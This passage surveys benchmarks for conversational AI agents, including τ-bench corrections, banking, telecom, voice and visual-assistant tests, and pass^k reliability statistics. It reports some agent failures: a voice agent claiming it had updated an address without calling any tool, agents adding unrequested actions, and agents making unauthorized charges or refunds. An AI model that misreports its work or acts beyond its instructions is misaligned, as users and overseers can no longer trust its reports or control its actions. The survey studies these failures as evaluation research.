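Princeton's researchers removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the best of 13 agents solved 58.8% of the full set. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* contains the other 26 tasks, and the best score on it is 83.1%. Removing tasks can make a test easier, but repairing them raised scores by similar amounts. The faulty share is 48%, more than the 30% that a 70% ceiling would suggest, because agents can still pass some faulty tasks. In December 2025 the Princeton researchers also withdrew the results of one type of agent, whose worked examples included tasks from the test.

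In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, which includes more than 75 task corrections, according to EvalScope. The corrections remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and fix impossible constraints, according to Sierra's documentation, *τ-Bench*. In its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, Sierra credits many of them to the Amazon audit and to outside contributors, including Anthropic. The release also added τ-Voice, for spoken conversations, and a set of banking tasks, which brought the total to 375 tasks in four domains (Harbor's *tau3 bench*).

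Scores from before the corrections are not comparable with later ones, even when both are labeled "τ-bench airline". For the three models that Cuadron's team tested, the older airline scores were too low by 9 to 34 points and the older shop scores by 3 to 9. The error varies so much between models that adding a fixed amount won't correct an old score, so GPT-4o would need a new run to replace its 35%. The older domains have become fairly easy for current models. The best ones now routinely pass 80% of the tasks in them, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on its leaderboard.

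### Searching company documents during the conversation

In the shop and airline tasks, the agent gets the entire policy at the start. Employees of a real company often have to find the relevant rule while the customer waits. The banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) test whether an agent can do this. The fictional bank has 698 documents on its accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures, totaling about 195,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The 97 tasks require an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the longest task requires 33 calls.

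The agent begins with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right procedure won't know the name of the tool it requires. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Because of the rules for that card and the card's recent transactions, the agent has to cancel it instead.

The simulated customer follows conditional rules at important points and otherwise speaks freely. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket, and the agent has to revise its plan. As in the older domains, the final state of the database determines the score.

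Shi's team tried to avoid the faults of the older tasks. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one and completed it by hand, using only the documents listed as necessary. After the experiments, reviewers reread the runs to look for unintended shortcuts. Agents without access to the documents solved only about 2% of the tasks, so an agent can no longer score well by doing nothing. The simulated customer made errors serious enough to spoil the task in 4 of 194 conversations.

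The researchers compared agents that searched the documents by keyword, by meaning with embeddings (numerical representations of text), or by exploring them as files in a terminal. In another condition, the agent received exactly the documents it needed instead of searching for them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the terminal, which was the best search method on average, and with the documents supplied.

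| Model, with high reasoning effort | Searching with a terminal | Given the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7 | 33.3 |

Supplying the documents helped every model, but even the best model still failed about 60% of the tasks. Searching is therefore only part of the difficulty, because agents also have to work out how the rules combine and apply them correctly during a conversation. When given all 698 documents at once, models scored about 12% at best, which was worse than when they searched.

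Agents with similar scores can keep customers waiting for very different lengths of time. GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 to complete a task with the terminal and ran 2.3 times as many commands.

Scores have risen quickly since the release. In Sierra's update, GPT-5.5 leads with 37.4%, and its pass^4 (success in all four attempts) is 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which reports the firm's own runs, lists newer models at the top, with Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These three scores differ by less than one task out of 97. All three models do better than Claude Opus 4.5 did when given the right documents, although the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

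### How agents fail at the bank

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and then grouped the explanations, so the shares below are approximate.

About 23% of the failures involved poor searching or unfounded assumptions. In one task, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although other kinds of account have referral bonuses too. Asking the customer or searching more broadly would have cleared up the misunderstanding. This resembles the premature answers in the experiments with divided instructions, except that here the agent could also have looked up the missing information.

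Another 14.5% came from rules that interact. For example, one customer wants the highest interest on savings and will open other products to get it. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take a particular credit card. Many agents recommended that combination, but a different savings account pays more without any bonus.

In about 5% of failures, the agent did things in the wrong order. For example, the bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a customer has an open dispute about a transaction. When a customer asked to file a dispute and raise their limit, many agents handled the requests in the order they heard them and didn't notice that one could block the other.

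Agents trusted the customer too much in roughly 4% of failures. In one scenario, the agent files a dispute and the system shows that it is still under review. The customer later says that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking the claim.

Sierra found that stronger models search again when the conversation takes a new direction. If a customer mentions a medical emergency halfway through, a separate procedure may apply, and an agent that searched only at the start will miss it. GPT-5.5 nevertheless searches 9.1 times per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries are more precise. Many other models complete the right actions and then add one that the customer didn't request, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card. The extra dispute changes the database, so the agent fails the task.

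## Tasks in which the user must act or speak in real time

The customers in the shop and airline tasks only talk, and the agent makes every change. Technical support often can't work that way, because a phone company's agent can edit a customer's account but can't switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone. A test has dual control when both the agent and the user can change the environment. Sierra's τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added 114 dual-control tasks set at a phone company.

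The agent has 13 tools for looking up customers and changing their accounts, for example to turn on roaming. The simulated customer has 30 tools that operate a simulated phone. Half of them read something, such as the status bar, and half change something, such as a setting or the position of the SIM card.

### A phone with two faults

In one task, a customer named John Smith has had no service for a few hours. Airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose, but neither he nor the agent knows this. The agent finds his account and asks whether airplane mode is on. The simulator, playing Smith, calls a tool that reads the phone's network status, then replies that airplane mode is on and there are no signal bars. Smith turns it off when the agent asks, but the phone still has no signal. The agent then asks him to check the SIM card, and the phone doesn't recognise it. The agent has him take the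 card out and put it back, and the signal returns.

The user simulator may use a tool only to perform an action the agent has requested. It performs one action at a time and must base its answers on what the tools return. The agent sees the simulator's messages but not the output of its tools.

Sierra models this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action someone takes. "Partially observable" means that nobody sees the whole state, and "decentralized" means that the agent and the user each choose their own actions. In Smith's case, the model has these parts:

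- State (S): the company's records, the condition of the phone and the conversation so far. At the start, airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose.
- Actions (A): the agent and Smith can each call one of their own tools or send a message. Only Smith can toggle airplane mode, and only the agent can turn on roaming for his line.
- Observations (O): each sees the output of their own tools and the other's messages.
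- Transition (T: S × A → S × O): the rule that turns a state and an action into a new state and an observation. When Smith toggles airplane mode, the setting changes and he sees a message that it is off.
- Reward (R: S → [0, 1]): a score that depends on the state. Here it is 1 if the phone has service at the end and 0 if it doesn't.

Even in this easy task, the agent needed another exchange to find the second fault because it had only a partial view. The first reading of the network status already listed the SIM card as invalid, but Smith mentioned only airplane mode and the missing signal.

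### Building tasks from single faults

A program assembled the phone tasks from a set of single faults. Each fault has initialization functions that create it, solution functions that fix it and assertion functions that check the result. In the airplane mode fault, the initialization function turns airplane mode on, the solution function toggles it and the assertion function checks that the phone's service status is "connected".

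The faults form 15 groups, and faults in the same group can't occur together or are alternatives to each other. The program picks at most one fault from each group and combines their functions, which yields 2,285 possible tasks. For each task, it runs the initialization functions and then the solution functions, and confirms that every assertion holds at the end and that the task stays unsolved until the last solution function runs. Sierra drew the 114 test tasks from this pool to balance the number of faults (two to nine) and the customer's complaint (no service, poor mobile data or trouble with picture messages).

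The score depends only on the assertions, so the agent can repair the phone in any way. However, an unnecessary change to the account can go unnoticed if no assertion covers it. The full database comparison in the shop and airline tasks would catch such a change.

### What agents lose by working through a customer

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks in the 2025 experiments, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from the customer, Sierra ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in three modes:

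- Default: the agent guides the simulated customer.
- No-User: the agent controls all the tools, including the phone's, and works alone from a written ticket.
- Oracle Plan: the agent guides the customer but already has the list of tool calls that solves the task.

GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower in Default than in No-User, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Both modes use the same faults and company policy, so the No-User score measures how well the agent can diagnose and repair a phone, and the drop estimates how much performance it loses by having to work through a user.

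Some of the estimated drop may come from missing information rather than poor explanations. The ticket gives an agent working alone the customer's name and number, a summary of the problem and the condition for success, all of which an agent talking to the customer has to ask for or infer. The agent working alone also reads the phone's full output instead of a customer's summary. The simulated customer's mistakes also contribute to the drop.

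Diagnosis was also hard for these models. Both, especially o4-mini, did better in Oracle Plan than in Default. As tasks required more actions, the gap between No-User and Default shrank from 30–40 points to under 20, because the agents increasingly failed even when they worked alone. In Default, success was close to zero on tasks that required more than seven actions.

Current models have nearly solved the phone tasks. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%, or about one failure in 114 tasks, and the lightweight model GLM-4.7-Flash reaches 98.8%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Having to work through this particular customer can lower such models' scores by only about a point, since they couldn't score above 100% even if they did the tasks alone.

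A real customer may still be harder to guide than a simulated one. Sierra concedes that τ²-bench doesn't explicitly model the gap between expert and novice, where the expert must work out what the customer understands and adapt the explanation. The simulator's personas cover a little of this. They include an office administrator who is comfortable with phones and a retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and worries about losing photos. The 2025 agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. Oddly, they did no better with a simulator that had no persona than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse.

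### Errors by the simulated customer

Sierra had two annotators review each of 200 conversations for errors by the simulator, such as contradicting its instructions or misusing a tool. An error was critical if it made the task impossible for the agent.

| Task set | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone company | 50 | 16% | 6% |

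Sierra credits the improvement to the customer's tools. A simulator without tools has to rely on a long written instruction for every fact and for what the customer would want in each situation, and it can forget or invent details. When the agent asks Smith about his SIM card, the simulator uses a tool to check the phone, so the answer is the same no matter how the conversation reached that question.

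The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between different kinds of task, and nobody had yet given the shop and airline customers tools to see whether their errors fell. Critical errors also occurred in only three conversations at the phone company and six at the shop, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in all errors, from 20 conversations to 8, is more convincing.

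### Phone calls

On a phone call, a customer may interrupt the agent, say "mm-hmm" to show they are listening, or turn away to answer someone in the room. Unlike in a text chat, the agent has to decide almost immediately whether to respond. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 278 shop, airline and phone-company tasks from τ²-bench. The tools and policies are the same as in the text version, so voice and text scores are comparable.

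The test program divides a call into ticks of 200 milliseconds. In each tick, the agent and the simulated caller exchange 200 milliseconds of speech or silence, so both can talk at once. The voice services measure time by the audio they receive, not by the clock, so the program can pause a call while GPT-4.1 writes the caller's next words. A speech synthesizer then reads them in one of seven voices, and the program can add noise and phone-line distortion.

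Fixed time thresholds and language models determine when the caller speaks. The caller answers after the agent has been silent for one second. While the agent is talking, one model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should say "mm-hmm". If the agent interrupts, the caller keeps talking for one second before giving way. If the caller interrupts, it keeps talking for up to five seconds.

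One caller wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Google's agent said hello while the caller was still explaining the problem. A minute later, the caller interrupted to say which request to handle first, and the agent stopped talking but said nothing for five seconds. When the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else, the agent stopped again and answered, "Sure, take your time." When the caller later said "mm-hmm", the agent correctly kept talking.

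Ray and colleagues tested three voice systems on clean and realistic calls. Clean calls have American accents, no background noise and no interruptions by the caller. Realistic calls add other accents, noise, lost audio, coughs, remarks to other people and interruptions. The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of tasks solved, and the last two describe behaviour in realistic calls.

| Voice system | Clean | Realistic | Caller's turns interrupted | Irrelevant sounds correctly ignored |
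|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31 | 26 | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 51 | 38 | 84% | 57% |

GPT-5 solved 85% of the same tasks by text, and the older GPT-4.1 solved 54%. Most of the drop in success therefore appears as soon as the agent has to speak, even when the call audio is perfect. In conversation, OpenAI's system almost never failed to respond, but it also responded to coughs and "mm-hmm", while xAI's talked over the caller nearly once per turn.

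On the shop tasks, Ray and colleagues added the difficulties to clean calls one at a time. Accents lowered the average score by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered xAI's score from 48% to 30% but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The figures for single factors are only rough, because xAI scored higher with all the difficulties together (39%) than with accents alone. The accents were synthetic, and real speakers might be easier or harder to understand.

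Two raters examined 91 failed calls on tasks that models could do by text or that most voice systems could do on a clean line. They attributed the first critical error to the agent in 77 calls. Many agents failed to identify the caller because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out. Others made mistakes unrelated to hearing. One told a caller, "I've updated your shipping address", without having called any tool.

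Voice agents have improved quickly since then. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. That model reasons before it speaks, and it scored 29 points higher than the previous best. In Artificial Analysis's own runs, reported in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, the same model scored lower, at 52.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 39.8%. Sierra reports about 85% for the best text agents, which is about 18 points above its own result for Grok and 33 points above Artificial Analysis's.

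The simulated caller is in some ways easier to deal with than a real one. Ray and colleagues describe it as more patient, with perfect memory, and it instantly carries out instructions such as reinserting a SIM card. It also reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so it never mishears. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later voice benchmark, criticises existing tests because nothing happens in them between utterances. No system solved more than 67.4% of the tasks in any of its six simulated worlds, or more than 53.3% in the world that keeps changing on its own.

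### Advice during physical tasks

A cook who asks an assistant for help can't pause the cooking while waiting for an answer. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch a task from the user's point of view and give advice. The assistant can't touch anything, so it affects the result only by changing what the user does next. Most earlier tests played the assistant a recording, which its advice couldn't change, and compared its remarks with reference answers.

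The benchmark has 315 scenarios: 150 in a kitchen, 75 in an apartment and 90 in a copy of an iPhone's settings. A model that can process images plays the user. It plans its own actions, carries them out in the simulation and revises them in response to advice. Its persona sets its skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. The assistant is told the user's speed and tolerance for interruptions but has to infer the user's skill and trust in AI.

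A capable model simulating the user might cook without mistakes, leaving the assistant nothing to correct. The test program therefore takes control of the user's actions at set points and introduces mistakes, such as skipping a step or picking the wrong ingredient. It also notifies the simulator that this is a test, so that what the user says matches what the user does. The simulator regains control once the assistant has identified the mistake and persuaded the user to correct it.

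A task counts as solved only if the user finishes within 2(T + α), where T is the time an error-free run takes and α is an allowance for the scheduled events. In the main comparison, the assistant's advice arrives after a short fixed delay in the kitchen and apartment, and immediately in the phone settings. In a further experiment, the delay depends on the model's real processing time. In the apartment, one tick of the simulation represents 1.2 seconds, in which the user can walk a metre. Advice that takes five seconds to produce arrives five ticks later, when the user may be five metres away.

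| Assistant | Kitchen, fixed delay | Kitchen, real delay | Apartment, fixed delay | Apartment, real delay | Phone settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1 | 31.8 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9 | 33.1 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 83.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2 | 28.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 90.4 |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7 | 42.7 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 44.1 |

Without real delays, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon average 53.5% and 53.4%, but both score very high on phone settings and very low in the apartment. Real delays roughly halve their kitchen scores, because a correct warning often arrives after the mistake. With the same delays, the kitchen score of Muse Glimmer, a model with downloadable weights, does not drop, and it ranks first there.

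Yet Muse Glimmer gave poor advice. Two language-model judges compared each exchange in the kitchen with the true state of the simulation, and Muse Glimmer scored 21.6% for overall quality, against 76.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Users can evidently finish some tasks despite bad help. Success also depends heavily on the user's ability. When Zheng and colleagues paired the small model Qwen3.5-4B with a simulated novice played by Gemini 3.7 Flash, the user finished 33.3% of a set of kitchen tasks in time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the novice, the user finished 64.4%. The success rate in this kind of test therefore reflects both the assistant and the simulated user.

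Human rankings give the quality score some support. Zheng and colleagues had 45 participants cook in the simulation with three unnamed assistants and rank them. The score matched the participants' preference in 78.5% of the pairwise comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The simulated users made the same kinds of mistakes as the participants and wrote messages of similar length, but they spoke to the assistant far more often. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this is because the program repeatedly prompts the simulator to decide whether to speak.

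### When conversation helps the agent

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tasks with and without a conversation. An agent watches a 10- to 30-second first-person video, such as one of someone looking at a shop shelf, and uses tools to carry out the person's requests. One request is to check whether "this wine" costs more than $100 and, if so, to add the cheapest sweet wine from the same place to the cart. The agent has to recognise the bottle, look up facts that the video doesn't show and change a database. It passes if it makes all the necessary tool calls and leaves the database in the correct state.

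The 1,590 tasks run in three modes. In static mode, the user gives the complete request in one message, as in a single-round benchmark. In easy mode, the user reveals it over an ordinary conversation. In hard mode, the user may also be impatient, mention irrelevant details or end the conversation if the agent's replies are too long. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, for five of the eight models.

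| Model | Static | Easy conversation | Hard conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 26.0 | 24.7 | 15.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.9 | 22.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.3 | 24.8 | 17.2 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 16.9 | 11.2 | 12.0 |

Five of the eight models did better in an easy conversation than when given the complete request, whereas every model in Laban and colleagues' experiments did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. The user presents one requirement at a time, which does some of the agent's planning, and objects to mistakes, such as being offered a bitter wine after asking for a sweet one. Laban's simulated user moved on to the next piece of information without objecting.

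The scoring may also explain part of the advantage. Some models asked the user a question in static mode, where nobody could answer, and the benchmark counts that as an immediate failure. A model that asks questions too readily would therefore seem worse at the task itself than it is.

To keep the simulated user on script, Liu and colleagues had one model write each message, a second check it and send back anything that broke the rules, and a third track progress. This raised the share of conversations in which the simulated user made no mistakes from 89% to 98%, according to a language-model judge. Replacing the model behind the simulated user with GPT-5.6 Luna changed most agents' scores by one to four points but did not change their ranking.

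## Measuring reliability over repeated conversations

A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs to know whether it will get the same request right every time. An average success rate doesn't show this, so Laban's team measured unreliability separately, and Sierra introduced pass^k with τ-bench. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where unit tests can identify a working attempt, but a customer has only one conversation, and a wrong refund goes out before anyone can compare attempts.

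### Estimating the two measures

Suppose an agent solves a particular task with probability p and its attempts are independent. All k attempts then succeed with probability p^k, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for this task

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Since p is unknown, a tester runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. Substituting c/n for p overestimates pass^k on average. For example, suppose an agent solves a task half the time, so that the true pass^2 is 0.25, and the tester runs the task twice. Both runs succeed a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of 1; exactly one succeeds half the time, which gives 0.25; and both fail a quarter of the time, which gives 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.375.

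Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this method amounts to drawing k runs with replacement, so one successful run can count several times. The unbiased method uses groups of k different runs. There are C(n, k) such groups, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. Each group is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so the share of groups with only successes is correct on average:

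pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula finds the share of groups that contain only failures and subtracts it from 1.

For example, if an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 0.32. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes a success and pass@4 is 1. This is only an estimate, since an agent with a true success rate of 75% would still fail four times in a row about once in 256 tries.

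The unbiased estimate of pass^k is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell weak agents apart. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore uses the biased method, which gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.62%, compared with 25.25% in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*. The lower figure is the share of tasks that the model solved in all 20 runs.

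### Two agents with the same average

Imagine a steady agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, and an erratic agent that solves every task half the time. Both average 50%, but their other scores move apart as k grows (all in percent):

| k | Steady agent, pass^k | Steady agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Erratic agent, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
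| 2 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 6 | 94 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

Pass^4 has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Applying the formula to the overall average of 50% would give both agents a pass^4 of 6%.

Both agents serve the same share of customers correctly. If four customers bring four tasks chosen at random, either agent gets all four right one time in 16. The steady agent's advantage is that its failures are predictable, so a company can find out which requests it can't handle and send those to staff. The erratic agent is more useful where a program can check each attempt and have the agent try again.

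Real models differ in the same way. Thinkingbox, Microsoft's test of business workflows, has 507 tasks in five areas, including hotel bookings and car insurance. In one task, a guest asks for a quiet room. The agent has to get the booking reference and the details of the request, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. It fails if it tells the guest the request is on the booking when the booking's request field is still empty.

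*One Success Isn't Reliability* covers 18 models with 20 runs per task. The table shows five of them, and its last column is calculated from the number of tasks each model solved in every run.

| Model | Average success (%) | Solved at least once in 20 runs (%) | Solved in all 20 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
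| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 89.3 | 7.5 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have average scores within a point of each other. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time, which makes it close to the steady agent. Kimi-K3 solved 68 every time and failed only 31 every time, and its results varied on the other 408.

Thinkingbox counts API errors and other system failures as failed runs. If 1% of runs crashed at random, a perfect agent would solve only about 82% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of the test that reports such failures separately.

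Agents are also inconsistent when there is no user to talk to. In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models three times each on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Each task is one complete request and is scored on the final state of the database. Kimi-K3 did best, with an average of 73.8%. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once (Pass@3) and 58.8% all three times (Pass^3). If it had the same chance of success on every task, Pass@3 would be about 98% and Pass^3 about 40%. If it always solved the same tasks, both would be 73.8%. Its results fall between these two cases.

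The best Pass^3 rose to 68.7% when agents could write programs that call the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved this score, up from 50.8% without programs. Across all models, programs cut the average number of separate tool calls per task from 60 to 16. Fewer calls may leave fewer chances for error, though the programs also helped with counting and filtering.

Reinforcement learning on similar tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on Thinkingbox from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found that the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

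More runs don't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the noise between runs from the differences between tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

Increasing N shrinks only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty. The 7.3-point figure applies to conclusions about similar tasks outside the benchmark. For the agent's average on those 20 tasks alone, only the noise between runs matters.

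### What changes from one run to the next

An agent's results can vary for at least five reasons:

- The agent's sampling: even with the temperature at zero, rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can change a model's output.
- The simulator's sampling: the simulated customer's messages also differ from run to run.
- The wording of the request: one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan".
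- Faults in tools: a booking system may time out or return only part of a record.
- Differences between users: some customers are patient, and others leave out details or make mistakes.

Pass^k on τ-bench reflects variation from both the agent's and the simulator's sampling but can't separate the two, because Sierra keeps the customer's instruction and the starting database the same and lets only the sampled messages vary. It reflects differences in wording only as far as the simulator happens to rephrase things, and in Thinkingbox this is limited further because the opening request is the same every time. It reflects tool faults and differences between users only if the test deliberately includes them.

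The formula also assumes that runs are independent. If two runs share a database, a refund in one changes what the agent finds in the other, so Thinkingbox gives each run a fresh copy. Runs launched together may hit the same server outage and fail together. The pass^k from such a batch is a poor estimate of the chance of k successes on k different days.

The runs also differ slightly between agents, because the simulator reacts to what the agent writes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* used two language-model judges to check 19,390 of the simulated users' messages for contradictions and for unsupported claims that could affect the task. They flagged 6.3% overall, but 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2. Two human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged messages, so the rates are rough. Even so, some agents may have faced many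 more simulator errors than others.

The simulator's instructions and the model behind it also affect scores, but repeated runs keep both fixed. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a simulated customer broke the rules of the exchange on 4 of 50 tasks, and on none after a revised prompt spelled out the order of its actions. *OmniaBench* (2026) tested three agents with each of three models as the simulated user. The agents' ranking stayed the same, but their scores varied by about 7% of the mean on average, which is enough to matter when two laboratories use different simulators.

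Pass^k can overstate an agent's reliability when its success depends on the user. Suppose an agent always succeeds with patient customers and never with terse ones, and half the tasks have a patient customer and half a terse one. Its pass^4 is 50%, because all four trials of a task use the same customer. If four customers drawn at random made the same request, the agent would succeed with all four only one time in 16. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found demographic biases in simulated users on τ-bench, so adding more personas may not reproduce how results differ between real groups.

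### Reworded requests and failing tools

To measure how wording changes and tool faults affect reliability, a tester has to introduce them on purpose. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, extends pass^k to include both, as a function R(k, ε, λ). ε sets how heavily the test changes the request, and λ sets roughly how often a tool call fails. When both are zero, R equals pass^k.

At ε = 0.1, the test swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request and adds irrelevant details and corrections. The changes must not alter the correct final state, so the same verifier can score every version. The injected faults include timeouts, rate-limit errors and incomplete data. Retrying can fix a timeout, but an agent that receives incomplete data must first notice that something is missing.

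Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, with two runs in each condition. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (5 failures in 160 runs) with the original requests to 88.1% (19 failures in 160 runs) at ε = 0.2. Agents using ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents using Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its failures, recovered from 35 of 52.

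The effect of rewording is fairly clear for these tasks, but the differences between fault types are unclear. Rate-limit errors lowered success the most, but success was only 2.5 percentage points lower than with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs out of 80. Both models are also old, and the tests gave the agent a written task with no user to answer questions.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

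Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: how much of its accuracy it keeps when the request has new wording, a tool fails or the format of the data changes.
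- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, such as changing an account without authority, and how serious the violation is.

For a task with success rate p, consistency is (2p − 1)², so the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.2 on average, because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. Robustness is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when requests are reworded scores 0.9.

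The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that fails a task scores 0.19 if it was 90% confident of success and 0.96 if it was 20% confident. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser's team reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

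The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to search the web and work with files. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers used five paraphrases of each request, changed data formats, and introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%.

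Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool faults well, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

Other dimensions improved more. Recent models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely on average, though on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

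The comparison with accuracy depends partly on how the team measures consistency. An agent that never solves a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1 on it. A better model that solves the task half the time gets 0, even though its pass^k is higher. Some of the slow progress may therefore come from tasks that models never used to solve and now solve sometimes. That doesn't explain the sensitivity to wording, which the researchers measured separately. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each.

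### Harder users with the same goal

Most simulated users are cooperative, so an agent can look reliable because nobody has tested it with a difficult user. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, a simulator that searches for ways to make a conversation harder without changing what the user wants.

StressSim divides the simulated user's work into three parts. A tracker splits the goal into smaller goals and records which ones the agent has completed. A planner decides what the user should do next, such as withholding a detail until later or making a mistake. A third part writes the message. For each task, StressSim uses 20 trial conversations to search for planner instructions that cause the most trouble, leaving the other two parts' instructions unchanged. It tries several sets of instructions,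 keeps the most troublesome ones and has a language model write variations on them.

A user who never gives an order number would make any agent fail, so the search needs a test of whether the user behaved fairly. Language-model judges check two things:

- Information: the user must state or confirm everything the agent needs, before the agent supplies it.
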